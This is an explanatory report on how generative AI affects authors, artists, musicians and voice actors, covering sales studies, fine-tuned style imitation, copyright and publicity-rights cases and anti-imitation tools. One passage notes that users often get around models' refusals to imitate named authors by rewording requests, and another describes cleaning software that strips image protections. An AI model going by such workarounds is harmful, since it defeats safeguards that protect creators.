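Yet Reimers and Waldfogel found no such fall. In their data, the number of human-written books and the ratings they received stayed about the same, and authors who had published before chatbots arrived released more books than before. The latest version of their paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), adds that these authors' output without AI was stable, so the increase must have come from books containing AI text.

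Reimers and Waldfogel used ratings to measure readership, while Chakrabarty and colleagues measured revenue over a book's first months. Reimers and Waldfogel's figures also include traditionally published books, which may be safer from this competition, and they had to use changes over two months to estimate how many ratings a recent book would eventually receive. The sales records are better evidence of what self-published novelists earn. Reimers and Waldfogel's much larger sample is more persuasive on whether human authors have stopped writing, and so far it suggests that they have not, though authors can keep writing while earning less from each book.

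Readers may have gained from AI-written books. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that these books raised consumer surplus, the difference between what a book is worth to its readers and what they pay, by 0.4 per cent for 2023 releases, 3.3 per cent for 2024 and 7.2 per cent for 2025. The gain came from a larger supply of moderately popular books, many of them cheap, and not from any improvement in the best books.

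These estimates depend heavily on the method. In their January 2026 version, the same economists thought the gain could eventually reach a quarter to a half. The NBER summary put it at about 10 per cent for the peak release rate, and the latest abstract describes the gain only as modest. In the type of model they use, adding books always helps readers at least a little, so the model can estimate the size of the benefit but can't test whether there is one. It also leaves out the difficulty of finding a good book among 300,000 new ones a month. Tuhin Chakrabarty told Rogelberg that a little-known author's novel may no longer appear among Amazon's related books because so many AI-written titles match the same search terms.

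### Stock images and illustrations

A policy change at a stock-image marketplace allowed a better test of cause and effect than any book study. In December 2022 the platform began letting artists sell AI-made images if they labelled them, but banned them in many subjects because of legal concerns over brand names. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, compared subjects open to AI with those that stayed closed, before and after the change. A general slump in demand would have affected both groups. The platform also charged the same price for every image throughout, so price cuts can't explain the results.

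Goldberg presented updated figures in May 2026 at the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026). Total sales were 82 per cent higher than they would otherwise have been, but sales of images made without AI were 28 per cent lower. The number of active artists who did not use AI fell by 29 per cent, so part of the lost sales reflects artists leaving the market.

The result is strong evidence that AI images replaced human ones, although the comparison may exaggerate the size of the effect. Artists could move their work from the open subjects to the closed ones, which would lower sales in one group and raise them in the other. Buyers benefited because they had more pictures to choose from and the researchers' measure of quality rose by 10 per cent.

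For online illustration, the best evidence comes from Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) compares illustrators with comic artists on the site after the NovelAI image generator launched in October 2022. It uses this comparison because image generators of the time were poor at keeping a character looking the same from panel to panel. In the month after the launch, about 22 per cent of illustration posts contained AI images, against 4 per cent of comics.

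Kim and colleagues found that, among artists who did not adopt AI, illustrators cut their uploads by 10.1 per cent relative to comic artists. Those who linked to commercial pages, such as paid subscriptions, cut theirs by 14.3 per cent. Viewers also bookmarked illustrations less often, and artists who drew characters popular with AI users, such as Pokémon, cut back more than others. The study did not measure income, but lost bookmarks can reduce it, since illustrators attract viewers with free pictures and then sell them subscriptions or commissions.

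Some creators may publish less simply because a developer trained on their work. In 2020 the photography site Unsplash released 25,000 images for training commercial AI systems. Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* describes a study that followed the photographers, and Kim and colleagues report that those whose pictures were used then uploaded less. This reaction did not depend on losing sales, so it is more directly tied to the copying itself than any effect in the book market.

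Evidence on hired work is less specific. Goldberg and Lam mention studies comparing jobs before and after generative AI arrived, which found the largest effects in writing and coding. A client who stops hiring a copywriter may have replaced her with a chatbot, but these studies do not show whether the chatbot's developer copied her writing.

### Universal's statement to its investors

AI music on streaming services could reduce the income even of musicians whose fans never listen to it. Services commonly divide a fixed pool of royalties according to each track's share of plays, so more plays for AI tracks leave less for everyone else. StereoNET's *Deezer says AI music now makes up 44% of new uploads* reported that Deezer, a French streaming service, was receiving about 50,000 AI tracks a day by the end of 2025, up from 10,000 at the start of the year.

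Few people listen to AI tracks on Deezer. They get between 1 and 3 per cent of the service's streams, and in some months of 2025 up to 85 per cent of those were fraudulent, according to TechRepublic's *Deezer Moves to Demonetize AI-Generated Music Streams Amid Widespread Fraud*. At that rate, genuine plays of AI tracks make up less than half of one per cent of all streams. Fraudsters typically use bots to play their own tracks and collect the royalties, but Deezer excludes fraudulent plays when it calculates royalties.

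Universal Music Group, the largest record company, used similar figures to reassure investors on 5 March 2026. Its chief digital officer, Michael Nash, said Universal saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue" for its revenue, quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Sir Lucian Grainge talks AI strategy, Downtown, D2C, superfans, and more* (2026). The ten most prominent AI acts of 2025 ranked between about 7,000th and 92,000th in the world.

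The next month Anthropic quoted Nash in its defence against the music publishers, including Universal's publishing arm, that are suing it over song lyrics. According to Complete Music Update's *Universal Music has shot itself in the foot over AI fair use* (2026), the publishers argue that AI-generated lyrics dilute the market for songs. The quotation is damaging because it comes from the same corporate group and concerns the same kind of harm. But Nash was discussing streaming royalties, not the fees publishers earn from lyrics, and Claude writes words, not recordings. A loss too small to matter to Universal's investors can also still matter to a songwriter.

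Nash also attributed the lack of damage to Universal's contracts with streaming services, which remove purely AI-generated tracks from the calculation of its artists' royalties. The low figure therefore partly reflects protection that Universal negotiated, as well as listeners' lack of interest in AI music. That lack of interest may not last. A 2026 German study, described in Wolters Kluwer's *Music streaming debates series part 2*, found people less willing to pay for AI music than for human-made music, but fans of electronic music largely did not care whether the music was AI-made. A musician who releases electronic tracks without a label is unlikely to have a contract like Universal's, and has to rely on each service to find and exclude AI tracks.

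## Imitation of one author's or artist's style

The sales studies measure competition across an entire genre or website. People can also use a model to imitate one creator, who may then bear much of the loss. For example, a fan who has finished all of Bartz's thrillers might ask a chatbot for another in the same style.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

The easiest way to imitate an author's style is to name the author in a prompt, perhaps with some sample passages. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so its usual style tends to show through. In 2024 models, that style included clichés, ornate description and too much explaining.

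Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, among them Margaret Atwood, Salman Rushdie and Sally Rooney. They bought each writer's complete works as ebooks, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and used GPT-4o to write a plain description of what happens in each passage. Then they trained the model to turn the descriptions back into the passages. In one pair, the description says that a narrator buys coffee at an all-night shop, watches films and takes sleeping pills, and the passage is Ottessa Moshfegh's paragraph about those events. After training on hundreds of such pairs, the model can turn a user's description of new events into prose in something like Moshfegh's voice.

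Fine-tuning used about 583 times as much text as prompting, but that doesn't seem to explain its success, because authors with many books were no easier to imitate than authors with few. The researchers think fine-tuning works by removing the habits that mark a text as machine-written. Pangram, the detector used in the Amazon sales study, flagged 97 per cent of the prompted excerpts and only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones, so the sales study would probably have counted a novel written this way as human-written.

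### What readers preferred

The experiment covered 50 celebrated authors. For each author, three writers from leading American creative-writing programmes wrote an imitation of up to 450 words, for $75 each. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were given the same brief as the writers, which contained 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of what the excerpt should contain. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers served as judges, and no writer judged their own work. Judges chose between a human and an AI excerpt, shown side by side without labels. When judging style, they also saw the author's real passage.

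The researchers report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If readers choose the AI excerpt in 74 of 100 comparisons, its odds are 74 to 26, or about 2.8, and the human excerpt's odds are 26 to 74, or about 0.35. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 8. A ratio of 1 means readers had no preference, and a ratio below 1 means they preferred the human excerpt.

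The table gives each odds ratio and the approximate share of comparisons that the AI excerpt won. The shares for prompting are calculated from the odds ratios.

| | Prompting alone | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, closeness to the author's style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Experts, quality of writing | 0.13 (26%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
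| General readers, quality of writing | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

After fine-tuning, experts picked the AI excerpt for style a little under three times as often as the human one, not eight times as often, as a reader might assume from the ratio. This was still a large reversal, and it held for nearly every author, with 29 of the 30 fine-tuned models winning more than half of their style comparisons.

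*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) followed in January, covering the same 28 writers, 50 authors and AI models, and a smaller group of 131 general readers. Because it re-examines the same experiment, it can't independently confirm the earlier result. Chakrabarty and Dhillon settled each comparison by majority vote, which exaggerates any preference. On quality, experts preferred the human excerpt in 82.7 per cent of cases when the AI had only a prompt, but preferred the AI excerpt in 62 per cent after fine-tuning.

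In this study, GPT-4o with only a prompt won 12 per cent of its comparisons before expert judges, and fine-tuning raised that about fivefold. This answers one doubt about the first study, whose prompting results pool three models and 50 authors, while its fine-tuning results come from GPT-4o and 30 authors. Some of the reversal might therefore have come from the change of model or authors.

In their written reasons, general readers often favored writing that flowed well and was easy to follow. One faulted an imitation of David Foster Wallace for its unbearably long sentences, though Wallace is known for long sentences. General readers' preference for the AI's writing on quality may therefore be partly a preference for easy prose. This matters less to a publisher than to a critic, because people who like easy prose also buy books.

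### The $81 author

Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words, about the length of a novel, cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81. The creative-writing graduates would have charged $25,000 for a manuscript of the same length. The $81 excludes the ebooks and the labor of planning the novel, prompting the model scene by scene and editing the result into something readable. If that labor cost $5,000, the book would still cost about a fifth of what the human writer would charge.

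A 450-word excerpt is long enough to show a voice but too short to show whether a model can plant a clue in chapter three and resolve it in chapter thirty, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon decline to draw conclusions about whole books. Sales records help a little, since readers already buy full-length novels with substantial AI text, but as far as anyone can tell, few of those novels imitate a known author.

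The models are also old, since GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all date from 2024 and much stronger ones have replaced them. The experts' dislike of prompted imitations is therefore poor evidence of what a chatbot would produce today if a fan asked for a thriller like *The Herd*. The fine-tuning result is more likely to still hold, because a stronger model is unlikely to imitate an author worse.

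A more basic limit is that the AI excerpts were compared with other writers' imitations of Atwood, and those writers may not be especially good mimics. The experiment left out Atwood's own writing because judges might have recognised her real passages or found them online. It therefore shows that a fine-tuned model can imitate her better than a talented young writer on a $75 commission. It did not test whether readers would like the imitation as much as a new book by Atwood, which is the comparison that matters for her sales.

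### Whether fame protects an author

Judge Chhabria thought AI-written books were unlikely to take many sales from well-known authors. Chakrabarty and Dhillon say their findings contradict him, because readers liked imitations of such authors, whose distinctive voices ought to be hard to replace.

They are right about the voice. But Chhabria was describing readers who look for books by particular authors, and the experiment hid every name. Someone who wants the next Atwood novel will not be satisfied by an anonymous book that sounds like her. In an interview, one of the writers in the study doubted that anyone wants a novel whose byline reads "AI generated text". Readers might also like the same excerpts less if they knew a machine wrote them. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that a blind test can't settle this, and add that a low enough price might win those readers back.

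Famous authors are probably safe for now from losing sales to imitations, as long as sellers are honest about who wrote what. False attribution removes that protection, and it is a different legal wrong. Honest imitation most threatens authors with a distinctive voice and few loyal readers, because a model can copy the voice and the author's name does little to protect sales. Bartz, whose books sell but who is less famous than Agatha Christie, may be somewhere in between.

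### Why copyright leaves style alone

Copyright protects an author's particular expression, such as the words, the composition of a picture, or a plot or character worked out in enough detail, but not ideas, techniques or style. One reason is that writers learn by imitating other writers, and they would need permission to do so if style were protected. V. S. Naipaul spoke of his early efforts to write like P. G. Wodehouse, and the novelist Benjamin Nugent has said he spent much of his twenties trying to imitate George Saunders.

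Chakrabarty and Dhillon answer that imitation used to take years of apprenticeship, which limited the amount of it and usually left the imitator with a voice of his own. Fine-tuning a model on 20 novels takes three or four hours. They also quote the law professor Benjamin Sobel, who argues that the choices that make up a style may be protectable in combination even if no single choice is. His argument would extend protection to some styles but not all, and a court would have to decide how many choices in combination are enough.

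A 1987 ruling shows roughly where the line falls between imitating a style and infringing copyright. Columbia Pictures' poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* was modelled on Saul Steinberg's *New Yorker* cover, which shows the world shrinking away beyond Manhattan. A federal judge in New York accepted that anyone may draw a map of the world as a self-absorbed New Yorker sees it. But he found infringement because the poster also copied details of Steinberg's drawing, such as particular buildings and the look of the lettering. He treated the shared style as one part of the expression. Style can therefore strengthen a claim based on copied details, but it can't support a claim alone.

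For novels, the equivalent details are the plots, characters and settings that Judge Stein considered in ChatGPT's outputs about Martin's books. A gloomy dynastic fantasy with its own characters would not infringe. Fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce memorised text, but Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon checked for this and found little overlap between the AI excerpts and the original passages.

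AI companies rely on the same boundary. EVOX Productions is suing Stability AI and others over about 104,000 car photographs, which it says were in the data used to train Stable Diffusion. According to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026), Stability replied in October that EVOX's claim over outputs is an attempt to protect a mere "look" of white backgrounds, camera height and lighting. The court has not ruled, and a hearing is due on 11 January 2027. This defence is good if the model's pictures share only those features, but it does not address EVOX's separate complaint about the copies used in training.

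Chakrabarty and his co-authors, including Jane Ginsburg, who teaches copyright law at Columbia, also treat outputs and training separately. They accept that the imitations are probably lawful in themselves, but argue that fine-tuning a model on one author's collected works should not count as fair use if people then use it to imitate that author. Under their proposal, a general-purpose model would have a better claim to fair use, provided its developer blocks imitations of individual authors other than parodies.

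Copying one author's books to make more like them is the most persuasive case for letting later competition count against the copying. The purpose is close to that of the originals, and the harm is likely to fall on the owner of the copied works rather than on a whole genre. Judge Alsup's objection still applies, because a human could lawfully write the same imitation. Authors would also gain something close to a veto over machine imitation of their style, though only where it depends on copying their books. The proposal would do less about users who prompt a model to imitate an author. Developers already train some models to refuse requests for writing "in the style of" a named author, but users can often get around the refusal by rewording the request.

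### *Andersen v. Stability AI*

In January 2023, the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and two other artists filed the first class action in this dispute, against Stability AI, Midjourney and the art-sharing site DeviantArt. They later added the AI company Runway as a defendant. They allege that the companies trained image generators on datasets listing billions of pictures from the web, including theirs, and that putting an artist's name in a prompt produces pictures that resemble the artist's work.

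Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the original complaint in October 2023. In August 2024, his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss*, issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, let much of an amended version proceed, including the copyright claims. One of those claims was that the models themselves contain copies of the artists' work. At this early stage, Orrick treated the lookalike pictures as support for the allegation that the companies had copied the artists' work, and did not require the artists to show that each picture infringed.

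The artists also brought claims aimed directly at the imitation of their styles. They argued that Stability had unjustly enriched itself because its product could mimic them, but the complaint tied that claim to the use of their works, and Orrick held that copyright law displaced it. They sued Midjourney under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. Midjourney's chief executive had posted a list of about 4,700 artists to advertise the styles its product could imitate, and five of the plaintiffs were on it. They claim that the list, together with user-made pictures that Midjourney displayed under their names, suggested that they endorsed the product. They also claim that each artist's recurring visual elements are "trade dress", the overall look by which buyers recognise where a product comes from.

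Orrick allowed both claims but accepted that nobody owns "simple, cartoony drawings" or "gritty fantasy paintings". He let the trade-dress claim survive because the artists had combined descriptions of their work with allegations about Midjourney's use of their names and the way its software connects names to pictures. The claim looks stronger for some artists than for others. Andersen's comic *Sarah's Scribbles* has a recurring young woman with big eyes and a striped shirt, a character that copyright might protect anyway. Grzegorz Rutkowski, according to the complaint, is known for lavish fantasy scenes in a classical painting style, a description that fits many other painters.

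In the *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), filed that January, the artists still wanted the court to decide for the whole class, among other questions, whether Midjourney took their trade dress by imitating their "distinctive artistic styles". On 28 September 2026 Orrick moved the hearing on summary judgment and class certification to 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). He has not set a trial date, though he wrote that he did not expect to allow any more delays. The copyright claims against all four companies continue, as do the Lanham Act claims against Midjourney.

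### Tools that try to block imitation

Some artists have tried to protect their work with software rather than wait for the courts. The best-known tool, Glaze, makes small changes to a picture before the artist posts it. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that Glaze compares the artist's style with those of artists whose work is out of copyright and picks one that is neither very close nor very distant. Glaze then alters the picture so that an image model would register something nearer to that style, while a person sees almost no difference. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on the altered pictures should get poor imitations of the artist's style.

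Tests have shown that Glaze can badly distort imitations even when the imitator trains on only a few altered pictures. Later work found that Glaze's changes follow patterns that recur across pictures, so other software can learn to remove them. *StyleProtect* (2025) describes a newer tool that blocked imitation better than Glaze and two others in its developers' own comparison.

Such comparisons rank tools by their average performance, which may be a poor guide to how well they protect a particular picture. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, tested six methods, including StyleProtect but not Glaze, on 300 artworks. They trained Stable Diffusion on one protected picture at a time, because one picture is enough to teach a model a style. A picture passed if its protection was strong enough that, going by human raters' judgements, about half of the imitations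 would fail, either because the style was gone or because the image was unusable. About 18 per cent of pictures failed when the same setting was used for every picture and visible damage was limited. Nearly half of the quarter that were hardest to protect failed.

The standard for passing is low, since up to half of the imitations may still work. When 80 per cent of the imitations had to be unsuccessful, with more visible changes allowed, between 12 and 35 per cent of the pictures did not meet the standard, depending on how the researchers measured style. Pictures that were hard to protect with one method also tended to be hard to protect with the others, so switching tools helps only partly. Kang and colleagues built a program that predicts how well each picture can be protected and chooses the method and strength for it. It cut the failure rate to between 2 and 4 per cent at the easier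 standard. But when the imitator first ran strong cleaning software over the pictures, most of the protection disappeared and no setting worked for many of them. The program could then only warn artists which pictures were at risk.

An artist who posts a protected picture can't update the copies that others have already saved, so the protection has to withstand removal software written later. The protection also does nothing for pictures that a developer collected before the artist started using the tool. If Stable Diffusion can already imitate Rutkowski from his name alone, altering his next painting won't change that. Only whoever controls the model can retrain it or block his name, and a person running a downloaded copy doesn't have to do either.

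A painter can change thousands of pixels without anyone noticing, but novelists can't really use this approach because readers would see the changed words.

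## Use of a creator's name, voice or likeness

People use AI to trade on a creator's identity in three main ways: they sell machine-written work under the creator's name, offer a product presented as the creator speaking, or clone the creator's voice or face. A thriller that sounds like Bartz competes with her books, but one with her name on the cover also takes money from readers who were trying to buy them.

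Training on a creator's own work matters less for using their name, voice or likeness than for imitating their style. A false byline needs only the creator's name, since any competent model can write the text. A chatbot that gives advice as a particular journalist can also work from the name alone, though it will be more convincing if its model has learned from the journalist's articles. A voice clone needs a small amount of the person's recorded speech, which can come from an interview or a phone call as well as a performance. In 2023 Microsoft researchers presented VALL-E, which could imitate a stranger's voice from three seconds of speech. It had learned how people talk from thousands of other speakers and used the short sample only as a guide to the new voice.

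### Books sold under a real author's name

In August 2023 Jane Friedman, who writes about the publishing business, found about half a dozen books on Amazon that she had not written but that were sold under her name. They covered her usual subject, how to write and publish, and she believed a chatbot had produced them. Amazon asked whether she had registered her name as a trademark. She had not, and the books stayed on sale until she wrote about them publicly and the press covered the story. The next month Amazon began requiring self-publishers to tell it when a book contains AI-generated text, but it does not tell buyers.

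Friedman had blogged since 2009 and suspected that AI models had been trained on her posts. If so, the training may have made the fakes sound more like her. But it was the byline that deceived buyers, and a model trained without her blog could have written a passable guide to self-publishing.

Friedman's legal position was better than Amazon's question suggested, because section 43(a) of the Lanham Act lets a person sue over goods that falsely suggest who made or approved them, even if the person has no registered trademark. Lawyers call this claim false association, or false endorsement when the goods seem to have a celebrity's backing. Buyers use the author's name on a cover to identify where a book comes from, so a false name fits the statute well. Suing is rarely worth the cost, though, because the seller may be anonymous and each fake may earn very little.

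A book about a real person is different because a biographer doesn't need permission to name the subject. When the journalist Kara Swisher published a memoir in February 2024, Amazon was also selling several apparently AI-written biographies of her, which may have misled careless shoppers.

### Grammarly's "Expert Review"

Grammarly, a widely used program for correcting prose, added a feature called Expert Review in August 2025. Paying users pasted in a draft and received AI-written comments "inspired" by a named expert. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* reported that the experts ranged from Stephen King and Steven Pinker to obscure academics, that some were dead, and that the company did not appear to have asked for permission to use their names.

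Julia Angwin, an investigative journalist and founder of the news organisation The Markup, learned from another journalist's reporting that she was one of the experts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting ‘Expert’ Feedback* (2026). On 11 March 2026 she filed a proposed class action against Grammarly's owner, Superhuman Platform, in federal court in Manhattan. The complaint alleges class-wide damages of more than $5 million, according to a *Wired* report quoted in FlowingData's *Class action lawsuit for Grammarly* (2026). Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, said the company would disable the feature and "reimagine" it to give experts more control.

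Angwin's main fear, rather than lost sales, is that someone who follows "her" advice and gets a bad grade or a poor evaluation will blame her, FindLaw explains. The complaint also alleges that the company used the experts' published work to produce advice they never gave, according to ClassAction.org's *Grammarly Lawsuit Alleges Software Uses Names of Journalists, Authors*. But all four legal claims, as ClaimDepot summarises them, concern the use of names, and none is for copyright infringement. That was probably a sensible choice, because Angwin would have had little to object to if Grammarly had attributed the same comments to "an experienced reporter", whatever the model had learned from her articles.

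### *Lehrman v. Lovo*

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice actors in New York. In October 2019 a stranger on Fiverr, a website for hiring freelancers, paid Sage $400 to read what he called test scripts for radio ads, and told her nobody outside would hear the recordings. In May 2020 another stranger paid Lehrman $1,200 for recordings and promised to use them only for academic research. Both buyers worked for Lovo, a company that sells text-to-speech software. In July 2023 the two actors heard a podcast narrated in a voice that sounded like Lehrman's. They found that Lovo was selling clones of both their voices, under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman.

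The actors sued Lovo in May 2024. Judge J. Paul Oetken ruled on Lovo's first motion to dismiss in July 2025 (*Opinion and Order*, 2025). He took the actors' account of the facts as true, as judges must at that stage.

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Survived | The Fiverr messages limited what Lovo could do with the recordings |
| New York's law on names, pictures and voices | Survived | It covers digital clones of living people |
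| New York consumer protection law | Survived | Lovo promised customers commercial rights it may not have had |
| Copyright: Lovo's use of Sage's actual recording in promotions | Survived | Lovo copied the recording itself |
| Copyright: training on the recordings | Dismissed, but the actors could try again | The complaint never explained what training involved |
| Copyright: the clones' speech | Dismissed | Copyright in a recording does not cover imitations of its sound |
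| Contributory copyright infringement by Lovo | Dismissed | The actors identified no customer who had copied a recording |
| Lanham Act | Dismissed | The voices were the actors' product, not a sign of its source |
| Fraud and other common-law claims | Dismissed | They repeated the contract claim, or New York's statute displaced them |

The copyright claim over the clones' speech failed because the Copyright Act expressly lets people make new recordings that imitate the sounds of an old one. Lehrman and Sage objected that the software could generate any speech in their voices, but they did not allege that it had reproduced their recordings. Oetken described their objection as asking for copyright in the voices themselves.

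Oetken's reasoning on the Lanham Act shows how little false endorsement law helps working performers. He accepted that a voice can function as a trademark and that a person need not be a celebrity to bring a false endorsement claim. But clients hire Lehrman and Sage to read scripts, so their voices are mainly what the clients are buying. He compared the case to an earlier one over a baseball calendar that included photographs of Babe Ruth, in which the Second Circuit held that the pictures showed what was in the calendar, not who had made or endorsed it. He also worried that the actors' theory would let them sue a newcomer who happened to sound like them.

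The actors did better under New York's Civil Rights Law, which forbids using a living person's name, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Lovo argued that the law's older sections didn't cover digital replicas of living people, since the state had added a section on replicas of dead performers in 2021. Oetken rejected this because New York's highest court had already held in 2018 that a computer-generated image can count as a person's portrait, so the legislature had no need to add living people. Lovo also couldn't avoid the law by calling the voice Kyle Snow. Its customers could be liable as well, so its promise of full commercial rights was arguably misleading.

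The legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet, in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (2025), reads the decision as leaving mostly claims under the right of publicity (ROP), the right to control the commercial use of one's own identity.

### The training claim that nobody decided

The actors renewed their claim about training. In October 2025 their law firm, Pollock Cohen, filed a brief, *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, that describes how they believe Lovo made the clones. They had no access to Lovo's code, so the account relies on Lovo's public statements and on how such systems usually work.

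The actors allege that Lovo converted each recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time, and that a neural network then learned which patterns in the chart go with which written words. They allege that Lovo refined the result in one of two ways. One method trains a program to generate speech that a second program, which tries to distinguish generated speech from the real actor's, will classify as real. The other adjusts the model until it is as likely as possible to produce the sounds in the recordings. Either method would process the recordings hundreds of thousands of times and produce a separate network for each actor. Lovo's chief executive had said that reading 50 sentences was enough to capture a person's tone and accent.

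Lovo argued that this was fair use. The actors replied that their case was stronger than the one Bartz and other authors brought against Anthropic, because Lovo had trained its software to replicate particular people and then sold the replicas cheaply to customers who might otherwise have hired them. That is closer to replacing a creator than anything a general chatbot does. Lovo also had the same purpose as the actors, to sell professional voice recordings.

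The actors' argument is weakest on market harm, because the copyrighted works were recordings they had made for one buyer. The clones competed for the actors' next jobs, which copyright in old recordings does not obviously protect. The Third Circuit's ruling against ROSS partly helps the actors, since it counted lost customers even though ROSS's outputs copied nothing. But Westlaw sold access to the headnotes ROSS had copied, while Lehrman sold his time and his voice.

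Oetken never ruled on this. After Lovo filed for bankruptcy, he paused the case on 28 May 2026, less than three weeks before a hearing on the training claim. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reported that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224. Even if the actors win every surviving claim, they may collect little.

### Cases about voices that continue

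Other suits may settle some of what *Lehrman* left open. David Greene, a former host of NPR's *Morning Edition*, says a male voice in Google's NotebookLM, which turns documents into podcast-style conversations, imitates his. Google has said it hired a professional actor for the voice. In October 2026, a California judge refused to dismiss the case (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*).

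If Google is right about the actor, Greene's broadcasts may have played no part in creating the voice, but he might still have a claim. In 1988 the Ninth Circuit let Bette Midler sue Ford over a commercial in which one of her former backing singers imitated her. Ford's agency had permission to use the song and used no recording of Midler, but it took her identity. The same would be true of a company that found an actor who sounded like Greene and sold the result as his voice.

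A proposed class action against Suno, an AI music generator, is closer to the dispute over training. The musician Jason Isbell and several others accuse the company of extracting and exploiting musicians' identifying attributes, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*. Book narrators and others have sued Google and Meta, alleging that the companies used their voices to develop AI or other voice technology. Both companies asked judges to dismiss those suits, MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reported in August. If these plaintiffs win without showing that a product sounds like any one of them, the right of publicity would cover training as well as imitation.

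### State law and Tennessee's statute

The right of publicity exists only in state law, and its scope varies by state. Angwin complains about this patchwork in a *New York Times* essay quoted in FlowingData's *Why sue Grammarly* (2026). Some states limit the right to advertising, while others extend it to any commercial use, and some protect only celebrities. New Yorkers have one year from first publication to sue. Lehrman and Sage got past that limit, for the time being, because Lovo's software kept producing new clips in their voices.

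Some states have passed laws specifically on digital replicas. The best known is Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024. It protects everyone's voice, including simulations of it, and lets record companies sue on behalf of artists under exclusive contract. It also bans distributing a tool whose primary purpose is to produce an identifiable person's likeness or voice without permission. A company selling an unlicensed Kyle Snow would be an obvious target, but NotebookLM would not, because imitating Greene is not its main purpose, even if he is right about the voice.

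### The Copyright Office's advice and the NO FAKES Act

In July 2024 the U.S. Copyright Office published the first part of its study of AI, on digital replicas. The Office concluded that existing laws left too many gaps and that Congress should create a federal right. The right would cover video, images and audio that "realistically but falsely depict" a person. It would protect everyone, famous or not, whether or not the use was commercial. People would be liable only for distributing a replica, and only if they knew that it was a replica of a particular person who had not agreed to it.

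The Office advised against extending the new right against false depictions to cover artistic style, because copyright does not protect style either. It took artists' worries seriously and thought other laws might help, such as the Lanham Act where a seller passes off an imitation as the artist's own work. It added that training on an artist's works in order to imitate them might, in some situations, support a copyright infringement claim.

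Congress has acted on only part of the problem. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, but it does not cover the cloning of a narrator's voice.

Senators first introduced the broader proposal, the NO FAKES Act, on the day the Office published its report. The latest version would create a federal intellectual property right in a person's voice and likeness (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). Platforms would have to remove unlicensed deepfakes (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026) and could owe up to $750,000 per work (Tech Times, *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System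 Clears Senate Panel* reported that a few senators had raised free speech concerns but thought they could resolve them before a vote of the full Senate.

On 30 September, Senator Ted Cruz single-handedly blocked a bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn that would let people sue over AI deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The bill was almost certainly the NO FAKES Act, which Blackburn sponsors.

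The bill covers voices and visual likenesses, but not false bylines or typed comments under a journalist's name, so it would not help Friedman or Angwin much even if it passes. Angwin calls it too narrow.

Denmark's government proposed a similar right in June 2025, but would put it in copyright law. Under the draft it published that summer, people could object when someone shared a realistic digital imitation of their face, body or voice without consent, and protection would last until 50 years after death. Parody and satire would remain lawful. The government planned for the change to take effect on 31 March 2026. The right would protect even people who have never created anything, and would cover sharing imitations but not training on recordings.

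### Should impersonation count against training?

A judge deciding whether training was fair use could treat impersonation as a market effect of that training. The best argument for this is that fakes can take sales directly from the creator. A reader who buys a guide falsely sold under Friedman's name wanted one of hers, whereas a reader who buys an unrelated AI-written guide may never have considered hers.

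In most cases the argument fails Judge Chhabria's causation test, because nearly all the loss from a false byline would probably have happened without the copying. If Friedman's blog were removed from the training data, the seller would still have her name, which is what makes the book sell. The same is true of Expert Review, and of any voice clone made from a short sample that a user uploads after training.

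Copyright would also often compensate the wrong person, because many creators do not own the copyright in their work. A publisher that owns an audiobook recording could license it for training, and a developer could then clone the narrator's voice. The narrator would not benefit unless a contract gave them some control over cloning. Much of the harm is also to reputation, and in the 2 Live Crew case the Supreme Court held that lost demand does not count as harm under copyright law when it comes from mockery rather than from a substitute.

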